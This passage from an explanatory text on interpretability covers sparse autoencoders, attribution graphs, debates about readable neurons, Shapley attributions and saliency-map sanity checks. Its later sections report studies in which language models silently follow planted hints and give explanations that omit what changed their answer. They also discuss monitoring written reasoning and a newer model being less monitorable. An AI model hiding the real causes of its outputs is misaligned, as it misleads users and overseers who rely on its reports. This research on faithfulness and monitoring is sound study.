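If features share neurons, someone who wants to read the network has to separate them. The main tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first.

The researcher picks one layer of the language model, runs a large amount of text through the model and records the layer's activations at each word. Each record is a list of, say, 4,000 numbers. The autoencoder turns that list into a much longer one, perhaps 100,000 numbers, each giving the strength of one candidate feature. Then it tries to rebuild the original 4,000 activations by adding up the features' directions in those strengths. Training adjusts the directions to minimise

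(rebuilt activations − original activations)² + *λ* × (sum of the strengths)

where no strength may be negative and *λ* sets how heavily the second term counts. That term pushes most strengths to zero. What comes out is a dictionary of directions and, for each word of text, a short list of the ones that are on.

In the toy case, strengths of 1, 1 and 0 for A, B and C exactly rebuild the activations (0.5, 0.87). So do 2, 2 and 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel. The first set sums to 2 and the second to 5, so the autoencoder selects the first. It would have produced 1, 1 and 0 even if the network had switched the features on at 2, 2 and 1. The autoencoder finds the sparsest description of the activations, and people have to assume that the network uses the same one.

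The features in the dictionary come without labels, so a person or another language model looks at the passages where a feature is strongest and guesses what they share. Researchers then check the guess by changing the feature's strength and observing the model's output. In 2024 Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) recalls that when the researchers amplified this feature, the model brought up the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant. This is much better evidence for the label than a list of passages about bridges, because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

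Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that the researchers on the same project had no estimate of the total number of features, and thought that finding them all might take more computing power than training the model had. Autoencoders also produce some features that never switch on and some that are duplicates. An autoencoder trained again from different random numbers may return a different dictionary, which is another case of underspecification.

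Researchers often judge a dictionary of features by how well each feature's label predicts where the feature will be active in new text. But when they trained autoencoders on language models whose parameters were still random, and which had therefore learned nothing, the resulting features could score well too. One proposed reason is that text already contains many regularities, and a random network preserves many of them. For example, a feature can be active on the word "Tuesday" as long as the network gives that word different activations from other words. Some features in trained models clearly come from learning, but the usual average scores often don't show whether a particular autoencoder has found them. Researchers therefore need to compare a trained model's score with one from a random network.

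### Tracing one answer

A dictionary lists what a layer represents, but a bank's applicant would want to know how those representations led to a decision. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing these steps and applied it to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues describe the results in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

The researchers first train a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that imitates what the model's neurons compute as well as what they represent. The one for Haiku had about 30 million features. They then choose one prompt and one word of the answer, and run the prompt through a copy of the model in which the transcoder replaces the neurons. They keep the attention heads fixed as they were in the original run. Where the copy's output differs from the original's, they add the difference back as an "error" that has no label.

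With all of that fixed, one feature's contribution to another is its strength times the weight of the link between them, and the contributions add up. Suppose a feature for Dallas has strength 2 and a link of 0.6 to a feature for Texas, while a feature for "state" has strength 1 and a link of 0.3. The Texas feature then receives 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, four fifths of it from Dallas. The researchers calculate this for every pair of active features, remove the weak links, group similar features together and draw the rest as a diagram from the prompt to the answer, which they call an attribution graph.

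In one case, the researchers prompted the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, Dallas led to Texas, and Texas, together with features for capitals, led to Austin. The graph described the copy, so the researchers checked this pathway in the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. A model that had only memorised "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair should not have changed its answer.

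In the addition example, 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 closest to the estimate. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Haiku had presumably learned to describe addition from texts that explain it, and separately learned to add by whatever method reduced its errors. A model's explanation can therefore describe a correct method that the model didn't use.

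An outsider could not have discovered this by testing, since both methods give 95. The graph therefore helps explain why a system gave a particular output, but it has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method fixes the attention heads in place, it does not explain why the model attended to one word and not another, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. The unlabelled errors can also contain part of the explanation. Each graph covers only one prompt, so a graph for 36 + 59 does not establish how the model adds larger numbers.

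Other groups can repeat the work, at least on simpler cases. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the American interpretability startup Goodfire, applies the method to a mechanism researchers already knew, so they could tell whether the resulting graph was right. In the autumn of 2026, a Goodfire researcher claimed that much of this machinery might be unnecessary.

### Are the neurons readable after all?

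Nick Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 study that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and he later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, he argues that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. He thinks most neurons have one central meaning, which researchers missed because they had poor tools and gave up too early.

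Cammarata went back to the cat-and-car neuron and suggested that the images that activate it most strongly might share a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes lower its activation. These extra cases matter because people can find a common theme in almost any set of pictures. "Pointed" is a better description than "cats and cars" if it correctly predicts the response to a pool table. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

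Some neurons respond to inputs that have no common shape. Cammarata proposes that these neurons develop through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then adds others related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata expects related things to share a neuron, whereas superposition predicts that a network will put unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time.

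Another of his examples shows what better tools can do. A neuron in a large language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on apparently random characters in web addresses and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

Then there are the numbers, which caused most of the excitement. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons, and in 2023 the automatic method could interpret 1.7% of them. Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger open model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (A pole is presumably one side of a neuron's output, positive or negative, so that each neuron counts twice.)

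The 1.7% and 90% figures, three years apart, are not directly comparable, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter thezvi, where he quotes the essay. In 2023 a language model wrote a short explanation of each neuron, a second step used that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and a neuron counted only if the predictions were close. For the new figures, a researcher and modern AI tools judged whether a neuron has one main meaning, and Cammarata allows that meaning to have small related offshoots. The "diy" neuron might well pass the new test but fail the 2023 one, since a short explanation such as "the letters iy" would not predict its response to "do it yourself". The 90% also refers to a different model and counts poles, not neurons.

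A sample of 500 neurons is large enough, since chance would move a figure of 70% by about four points either way. But the estimate lacks a fixed standard for "one main meaning" that two people could apply to the same neuron with the same result, and a measure of how often they would find a meaning in a neuron from a random network.

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) sets out what such a standard might require. A neuron's response to a concept depends on which examples the researcher chose, and studies seldom describe that choice precisely enough to be repeated. Wilam generates the examples at random from a stated distribution, repeats the process to see how much the measured response changes, and then shuffles the labels to see what results the method gives when there is nothing to find. He tried this on 188 elements of the Python programming language in a small model, and 19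 failed the checks.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and still sees several of the examples as polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* quotes him calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability." He also objects that, even if Cammarata's numbers were right, a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it fires together with another neuron. A researcher could then know the main meaning of each neuron and still miss what they do together.

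A rough calculation supports him. If an answer depended on 20 neurons and each had a 90% chance of being readable, independently of the others, all 20 would be readable only 12% of the time. Cammarata would reply that the chances are not independent. He compares the network to a crossword, in which each solved clue narrows down its neighbours, and thinks that understanding the whole may be easier than understanding a chosen part. Nobody has yet understood enough of a large network to find out who is right.

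Evidence from other groups is mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they trace circuits directly on the neurons. This removes one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder, although a circuit with few neurons may still contain some with several meanings. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied autoencoders to the early layers of the same network that Cammarata reinterprets. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that nobody had noticed by looking at single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. This suggests that studying single neurons misses some of what the network represents. But an autoencoder might also split a neuron that has a central meaning and a few offshoots,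 so the result does not decide between the two accounts.

Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, reports that very few neurons in Qwen3.8-27B serve a single topic or pattern. When he silenced about 4% of the model's 1.1 million neurons, it could no longer recognise a "tipping point" in a text but could still tell whether the text was about ecology or politics. He released the sets of neurons, which makes the test easy to repeat, but he does not disclose how he selected them. His classification may also differ from Cammarata's. He would count a neuron that responds to tipping points in ecology as mixed, while Cammarata might count it as having a single meaning.

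Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen preliminary. He suggests that reading neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels this idea "highly speculative". The essay has not been peer-reviewed, and he has promised a technical companion paper with the details of the language-model experiments. One later paper, *Neurons Are All You Need* (2026), cites his view as a conjecture that might explain its own results. Its method selected 30% of the neurons in a small Qwen model and recovered up to 91.5% of the performance that further training had produced on a set of maths problems, while other selections of neurons recovered at most about 28.5%. The experiment did not examine what the chosen neurons mean.

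The essay is most convincing about particular neurons. It gives good reason to doubt that a neuron is a meaningless mixture just because nobody has found its meaning yet. The cat-and-car neuron was the best-known evidence for such mixtures. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had made the related point that a network may use a coherent concept, such as the entropy of a gas, which the researcher looking at the examples doesn't know. How far this extends to whole networks depends on numbers that other people have not yet checked.

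### The opacity of learning

Recursive generalization is partly a claim about how a neuron acquired its meanings during training. Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that this history is opaque. Developers have the starting parameters, the data and the exact rule for every step, and can replay all of training. But they often can't explain why it went as it did or predict how it will go next time.

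Stein and Raidl compare training with complex systems in nature and find three causes. The first is sensitivity to starting values. They illustrate it with a formula that biologists use for animal populations, in which the next value is 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*). After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 leads to 0.530, while 0.52 leads to 0.996. In neural networks, a modest change in how developers draw the random starting values has changed test error by as much as 12%, and in one case determined whether training worked.

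Feedback is the second cause. Each parameter's step depends on the current error, which depends on all the other parameters, and the step then changes the error for all of them. This happens even in the two-parameter loan score. When training reached the third borrower, *a* was 0.24 and *b* rose by 0.091. If *a* had still been 0.1, the same borrower would have raised *b* by 0.119. You can follow this on paper for two parameters, but for billions, researchers have to run the training, watch it, and draw conclusions from experiments that do not always replicate.

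Finally, training is sensitive to the data and their order. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, researchers changed a single training image so slightly that no one could see the difference, and the trained network's answers changed on 16 of 30 test images. Someone who carefully compared the two sets of training images would have expected them to produce the same network.

From this Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because a learning process without these properties would be a different kind of learning. They suggest that trying to reduce opacity in any way other than building interpretable models from the outset might be "a pipe dream". Their argument is stronger for training than for the trained network. Once training stops, the parameters stay fixed, and a researcher can change one activation at a time and rerun the same input as often as necessary.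 The Texas experiment worked even though nobody knew how Haiku had learned about Texas. But a company that retrains its model may have to read the new version from scratch, just as it has to test it again.

Researchers can also read a model at intervals while it learns. Wilam tracked his Python elements across checkpoints spanning two trillion words and word-pieces of training text, and recorded which neurons responded to each element at every stage. Researchers could use this method to test whether neurons grow offshoots as Cammarata describes.

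### What a researcher can read today

How much a researcher can read depends on the model, even for the same task. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) examined where language models pick out facts from a description of a computer network. In Qwen3.5-4B, a single unit inside one attention head was enough to identify the right answer 99.4% of the time. In Qwen3-8B, a whole head reached 99.5%, but its best single unit reached only 53.9%, barely better than guessing. The researchers could not have predicted this difference from the heads' accuracy. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, says he expects the field to need separate tools for the neurons, the attention heads and the stream of activations that runs between layers.

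Language models are doing more and more of the reading, because a network with a million neurons is too large for people to go through by hand. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the parameters of networks that make clinical decisions, without any other tools, and asked it to diagnose faults and write new parameters to repair them. Using language models may be the only way to examine all of a large network. But nobody fully understands the language models either, so people need to check their findings by intervening on the network, as they would with any other findings.

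If the pneumonia team had its networks and today's methods, it could probably find a direction that represents asthma, turn it down and see whether the predicted risk rises. That would only confirm a suspicion the team already had, and a stress test on the patient's record would do the same. Training an autoencoder and going through its features would be more useful, because it might reveal a pattern nobody had thought of, such as the lower predicted risk for patients with a history of chest pain.

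But the team wanted to know whether the networks contained any other dangerous patterns, and none of these methods provides the complete list of patterns it would need. The autoencoder leaves part of the activations unexplained, an attribution graph covers one patient at a time, and even on Cammarata's figures a network with a million neurons would have tens of thousands of poles that nobody understands. Researchers can often show that a particular pattern is present in a network and affects its output, but they cannot yet show that a large network contains no other dangerous patterns. The team would therefore still have had its reason to leave the neural networks out of the trial.

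## Whether the explanations given for a decision are true

Examining a network's internal computations takes specialists and often gives only a partial explanation. A company that wants to explain a single decision to a customer can more quickly run a separate program that estimates which inputs mattered or, if the system is a language model, have the model generate an explanation.

An explanation is faithful if it names what really caused the output, and a convincing explanation may not be faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, as schools teach, but the model had added the numbers in another way. A printout of every weighted sum behind a loan refusal would be faithful but would convince few readers. Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, so someone has to test it against the model.

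### Sharing out the credit

Feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it moved the prediction up or down. These numbers are easy to find for the small bank's score, because each missed payment adds 0.43 and each house move adds 0.21, but in a neural network the effect of one input can depend on all the others. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the Shapley value as one of the leading approaches to attribution. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a shared cost among the people who incurred it.

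The method starts with no information about the applicant, reveals her inputs one at a time in a random order, and records how much each one changes the prediction when it arrives. An input's credit is its average change over all possible orders:

credit of *i* = sum over all groups *S* without *i* of [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, |*S*| is the number in the group *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are available. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, A and B, it is always one half, so the formula shrinks to

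credit of A = ½ × [*v*(A) − *v*(nothing)] + ½ × [*v*(A and B) − *v*(B)]

Mathematicians have proved that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. For example, the credits must add up to the whole difference being explained, and an input that never changes *v* must get no credit. This makes the method attractive to anyone who may have to defend an explanation. But a model needs all its inputs to produce a prediction, so somebody has to decide how to define *v*(*S*) when some are missing.

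Suppose a bank's model refuses every applicant who has missed a payment and uses no other information. Let A be 1 if the applicant missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if the bank charged her a late fee and 0 otherwise. In the bank's records, customers were charged a late fee only if they missed a payment, and always if they did, so A and B are always equal. Each is 1 for half the customers. The model's output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan, so its average is 0.5. For an applicant with A and B both equal to 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and this difference is to be divided between A and B.

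The "interventional" version of the Shapley value fills in a missing input with values drawn at random from the records, regardless of the other inputs. Given only B, it draws A at random, and the average prediction stays at 0.5. The "conditional" version averages the predictions for customers who share the available inputs. Everyone with a late fee also missed a payment, so B alone gives a prediction of 1.

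| Version | Nothing | A only | B only | A and B | Credit of A | Credit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The bank could honestly claim to have used Shapley values with either version. Under the interventional version, it would tell the applicant that it refused her entirely because of the missed payment. Under the conditional version, it would tell her that the missed payment and the late fee counted equally. She might then persuade the bank to refund the fee and delete it from her file, only to be refused again when she reapplied.

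Another weakness of the conditional version is that it depends only on the model's predictions for people like those in the records. A model that used the late fee and ignored the missed payment would make the same predictions for all of them, so it would get the same explanation. The two pneumonia models that started from different random values would also get the same explanation. For a patient with asthma and an inhaler, the conditional version gives each of those inputs a credit of −0.0225 in both models. The interventional version gives asthma −0.009 and the inhaler −0.036 in one model, and the reverse in the other. This difference between the models matters at a hospital that doesn't record inhalers.

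Still, one serious argument for the conditional version is that the interventional version runs the model on customers who don't exist, such as someone with a late fee who never missed a payment. The model never trained on such customers, so its output for them may be meaningless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the dispute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use because the conditional one treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland favor the conditional version for risk management, where they think impossible combinations lead to implausibly large credits for closely correlated inputs.

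Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application, contrasting credit risk with biological discovery. This seems right. A biologist may want to know that a measurement carries information about a disease even if the model ignores it. The refused applicant wants to know what the bank's model did with her file, which the conditional version doesn't show.

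Unused inputs get credit in practice too. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a simple linear model on 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. The model used only three of the measurements, but the conditional version also gave credit to the other seven. One of those seven was the patient's sex, so an auditor who relied on the credits might have wrongly accused the model of using it. They also found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten credits identical. With noise, no two patients share a value, so whichever measurement comes first in the order identifies the patient and gets all the credit. Each measurement therefore gets the same credit when averaged over the orders. Since the versions differ so much, Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the proof of uniqueness is meaningless as an argument for any one of them.

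They prefer a version that compares the applicant with a single reference person, called a baseline. This version gives no credit to unused inputs, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that an appropriate baseline is hard to choose. The refused applicant's missed payment gets a credit of 1 if the baseline is a customer who never missed a payment, but 0 if the baseline is a customer who also missed one.

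### Pictures of what the network looked at

The usual explanation for an image recogniser's decision is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that supposedly mattered. If a network calls a photograph "bird" and the map highlights the bird, most people will feel they have seen how the network did it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all.

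"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested maps that are meant to show which parts of an image led a network to its decision. It replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers were randomized.

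In another test, researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as it would for a network that could recognise digits.

The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Two other methods had mixed results. After the scrambling, a person could still make out the bird in their maps, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were unrelated to the original ones. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image (or by its difference from a blank one), so the image's shapes appear in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that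 traces outlines without using the network, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of these tests depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing several objects and two networks, each trained to name a different object. Guided Backpropagation passed the test because it highlighted the right object for each network and produced a different map for a random network. The 2018 result therefore does not prove that the method is useless everywhere. But the reply does not challenge the main lesson, that a plausible map is no evidence of faithfulness. If someone had drawn such a map for the pneumonia networks that could recognise the hospital, it might have outlined the lungs and falsely reassured people.

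Passing the tests doesn't establish much either. It shows only that a map depends on the network somehow, and the map can still highlight the wrong things. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* acknowledges that researchers generally don't know what the correct map would be.

### When two explanations conflict

With no correct explanation to compare against, people often run several explanation methods and hope they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

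The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets and eight models. One measure was the share of top inputs that two explanations had in common, so if two lists of five shared three inputs, the agreement was 0.6. Other measures covered whether the shared inputs appeared in the same order and pushed the prediction in the same direction. The methods often disagreed, for both simple and complex models and for tables, text and images. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no idea.

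Some of this disagreement doesn't mean that either explanation is wrong. The two versions of the Shapley value give different numbers for the late fee because they measure different things, and each does so correctly. But a person who reads "late fee: 0.25" usually can't tell what the number measures. Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is true either, since two programs that both use the conditional version will give the same number for the late fee and both mislead the applicant.

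This is also a reason to be cautious about the remedy in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), which trains the model itself so that different methods give similar explanations of it. That might produce a simpler model that is easier to explain, or it might only remove the disagreement that served as a warning. The paper takes no position on whether the explanations are right, and treats them as signals to use alongside other checks. A company could follow that advice by changing the top input in an explanation and seeing whether the decision changes.

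### Language models that state their reasons

Language models can explain themselves in plain English, and many write out a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. This text may not show how the model actually reached the answer, though it is easy to read it that way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and estimated that 244 of them treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 out of 42.

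The standard test is to plant a cause and see whether the model reports it. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, note the answer, and then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch. They then check whether the written reasoning mentions it:

faithfulness rate = switched answers that mention the hint / all switched answers

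Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert swayed models that never mentioned them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six types of hint on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint it had used in about 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a reader who trusts longer explanations would be misled more often.

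Models trained to reason at length may still be an improvement on ordinary language models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention such planted hints significantly more often. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too, where no hints were planted.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The test took 41,832 runs and produced 10,276 switched answers for the main analysis. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests three possible reasons for the difference. His hints were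 more explicit, the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and he used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

He scored the same answers in two ways, and the results show how much the definition matters. For the strict score, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the looser score, he accepted any answer whose reasoning contained certain keywords, such as "professor", and sent only the rest to a panel of three language models.

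| Hint | Strict score | Looser score |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The grading system expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model that mentions the professor's opinion and then builds a seemingly independent argument for the same option passes the looser test but may fail the strict one. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports an overall rate of 69.7% with the strict judge, 74.4% with keywords alone and 82.6% with the full looser procedure. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the twelve models on the strict score and first on the looser one. The 25% and 39% are therefore best read as results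 for particular hints and a particular judge. In all versions of the test, models fairly often leave out something that changed their answer.

A model's reasoning often mentions an influence that its final answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer, while in only 0.5% they appeared in the answer but not in the reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its reasoning traces and in none of its 819 final answers. The exact shares are uncertain because keyword matching is crude, and listed words such as "source" and "consistent" can appear for other reasons. Still, a customer who sees only the final answer probably gets a much less faithful explanation than the model's full output would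 provide.

The test has become more rigorous. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, gives only wrong hints, and only on questions the model answers correctly without one. It also replaces multiple choice with open questions, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can leave out the hint and still be faithful in what it does include. A network does so much computation at once that any explanation a few sentences long has to omit most of it.

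They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where the hint test classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. Then they applied other tests to those explanations. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed, which would show that the reasoning had mattered. It changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful explanations in many settings, and for 60% in one. In another test, they trained the model to forget single steps of its reasoning. For one of the models, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

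They also had the models explain themselves repeatedly. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 had about a 90% chance of mentioning the professor in at least one of 16 explanations, while the other two models had less than a 50% chance. When the hint was an answer key in the metadata, the extra attempts made little difference.

The objection works well against the claim that chains of thought are mere decoration, but it helps the refused applicant less. If an explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the real reason, at least one of 16 attempts will mention it about 90% of the time, but she receives only one letter, which will probably omit it. Every explanation leaves something out, but an account of a refusal that leaves out what tipped the decision doesn't explain it. If faithfulness means naming what really caused the output, such an omission makes the explanation less faithful, whatever we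 call it.

### When the reasoning has to be written down

How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the explanation is for. A mathematician can check each line of a proof written by a model, and the proof is valid or invalid regardless of how the model found it. An unfaithful explanation can also give someone a test to run. A saliency map that highlights the metal token at the edge of an X-ray may be wrong about the network, but it gives someone a reason to move the token and check the result. A lender with a legal duty to give reasons does need a faithful explanation, because the applicant is entitled to the bank's actual reason and not just a possible one.

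The strongest evidence that chains of thought are useful comes from experiments in which the model needs them. A clue like "the answer is C" takes no thought to follow, so there is little reason for it to appear in the reasoning. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tried harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The researchers wrote 131 clues, some of which required several steps of arithmetic or a small puzzle, and attached them to maths questions that the models could not otherwise solve. A model plausibly left out both its steps and any mention of the clue in only three of the 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning.

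METR counted a run as faithful if the model showed the steps of working out the clue, even if its reasoning never stated that it used one. The models were unreliable on the stricter test of whether the reasoning mentions the clue, even when the clues were complex. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues without it.

METR then gave the reasoning, but not the clue, to another language model, OpenAI's o3, and asked whether the first model had solved the problem or used a clue. o3 identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did about as well with clues so simple that the reasoning often failed to mention them, so the use of a clue can still be detected when the explanation leaves it out. But if only one run in a hundred used a clue, about four out of five of the runs o3 flagged would be false alarms.

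In 2026 Dhoot ran a related experiment on 11 models from six families, with 60 questions for each. Every model silently followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, by 3 to 38 percentage points. When a hint required a calculation, the excess was at most 5 points, and models that used the hint worked it out openly. It isn't clear whether the models didn't use the difficult hints because they couldn't decode them or because they were less inclined to follow them.

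Models also differ in which tasks they need written reasoning for. Most of the models in Dhoot's experiment had to write out their working for hints that involved multiplying long numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. These two still tended to mention such hints, which suggests that models do so as much from habit as from necessity, and further training could change that habit. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect what a model is doing from its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

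The evidence from hard tasks is encouraging for catching a model in the middle of a complicated plan, but it is less relevant to most of the decisions that people want explained. A language model that sorts loan applications could reject someone because of her postcode or first name without any intermediate steps, much as it follows a hint from a Stanford professor, and then give a sensible explanation that cites her debts.

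## Why people expect a man-made system to be simple

An applicant who distrusts the bank's explanation may still assume that somebody knows the real one, if not at the bank then at the company that built the model. She is relying on an argument that people seldom spell out:

1. People made this system.
2. People understand what they make.
3. So someone understands this system.

The second premise has a long history. In 1710 the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico argued that we can fully know only what we have made, because knowing a thing means knowing how it was put together from its elements. He thought people could be certain of geometry because they construct its figures, but that only God, who made nature, could fully know it.

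The expectation that the system will also be simple probably has another source. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do: work from its materials and the laws of physics, treat it as an agent with beliefs and desires, or ask what it is for and assume that it works. He called the third the design stance. It lets you predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven because you set it for seven, whether it has gears or a chip inside. The clock seems simple because the prediction takes only one sentence.

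A doctor who takes the design stance towards a pneumonia detector assumes it works as its designers intended, so she expects it to respond to the lungs. The networks that could recognise the hospital did what training rewarded, which only partly matched what their designers wanted. At the hospitals that supplied the training images, the output would usually have been what the doctor expected, so she would have had little reason to doubt that the detector was responding to the lungs.

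### Grown, not built

The argument goes wrong because "this system" can mean either the training procedure or the model it produces. People write the training procedure and can state every rule in it. They make the model only in the sense that brewers make beer. Brewers chose the grain, the temperature and the time for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast is alive and turns sugar into alcohol. By Vico's standard, they did not fully know the beer, because they did not put it together.

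On a podcast from the technical publisher O'Reilly, the Anthropic researcher Emmanuel Ameisen describes language models as "almost grown". His team studies them much as a biologist studies a mouse, by switching parts off and watching what changes. In one test, the team asked a model about Michael Jordan and about Michael Batkin, an invented name. They found neurons that by default push the model towards saying it doesn't know. Famous names activate a second group of neurons, which suppresses the first. When the researchers forced the second group on for someone who wasn't famous, the model answered anyway. No programmer had written this mechanism, and Anthropic's staff had to discover it by experiment.

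Growth is only a metaphor, though. Unlike a brewer, who can't track every molecule in the vat, Anthropic can look up every number in its models.

### Knowing every multiplication

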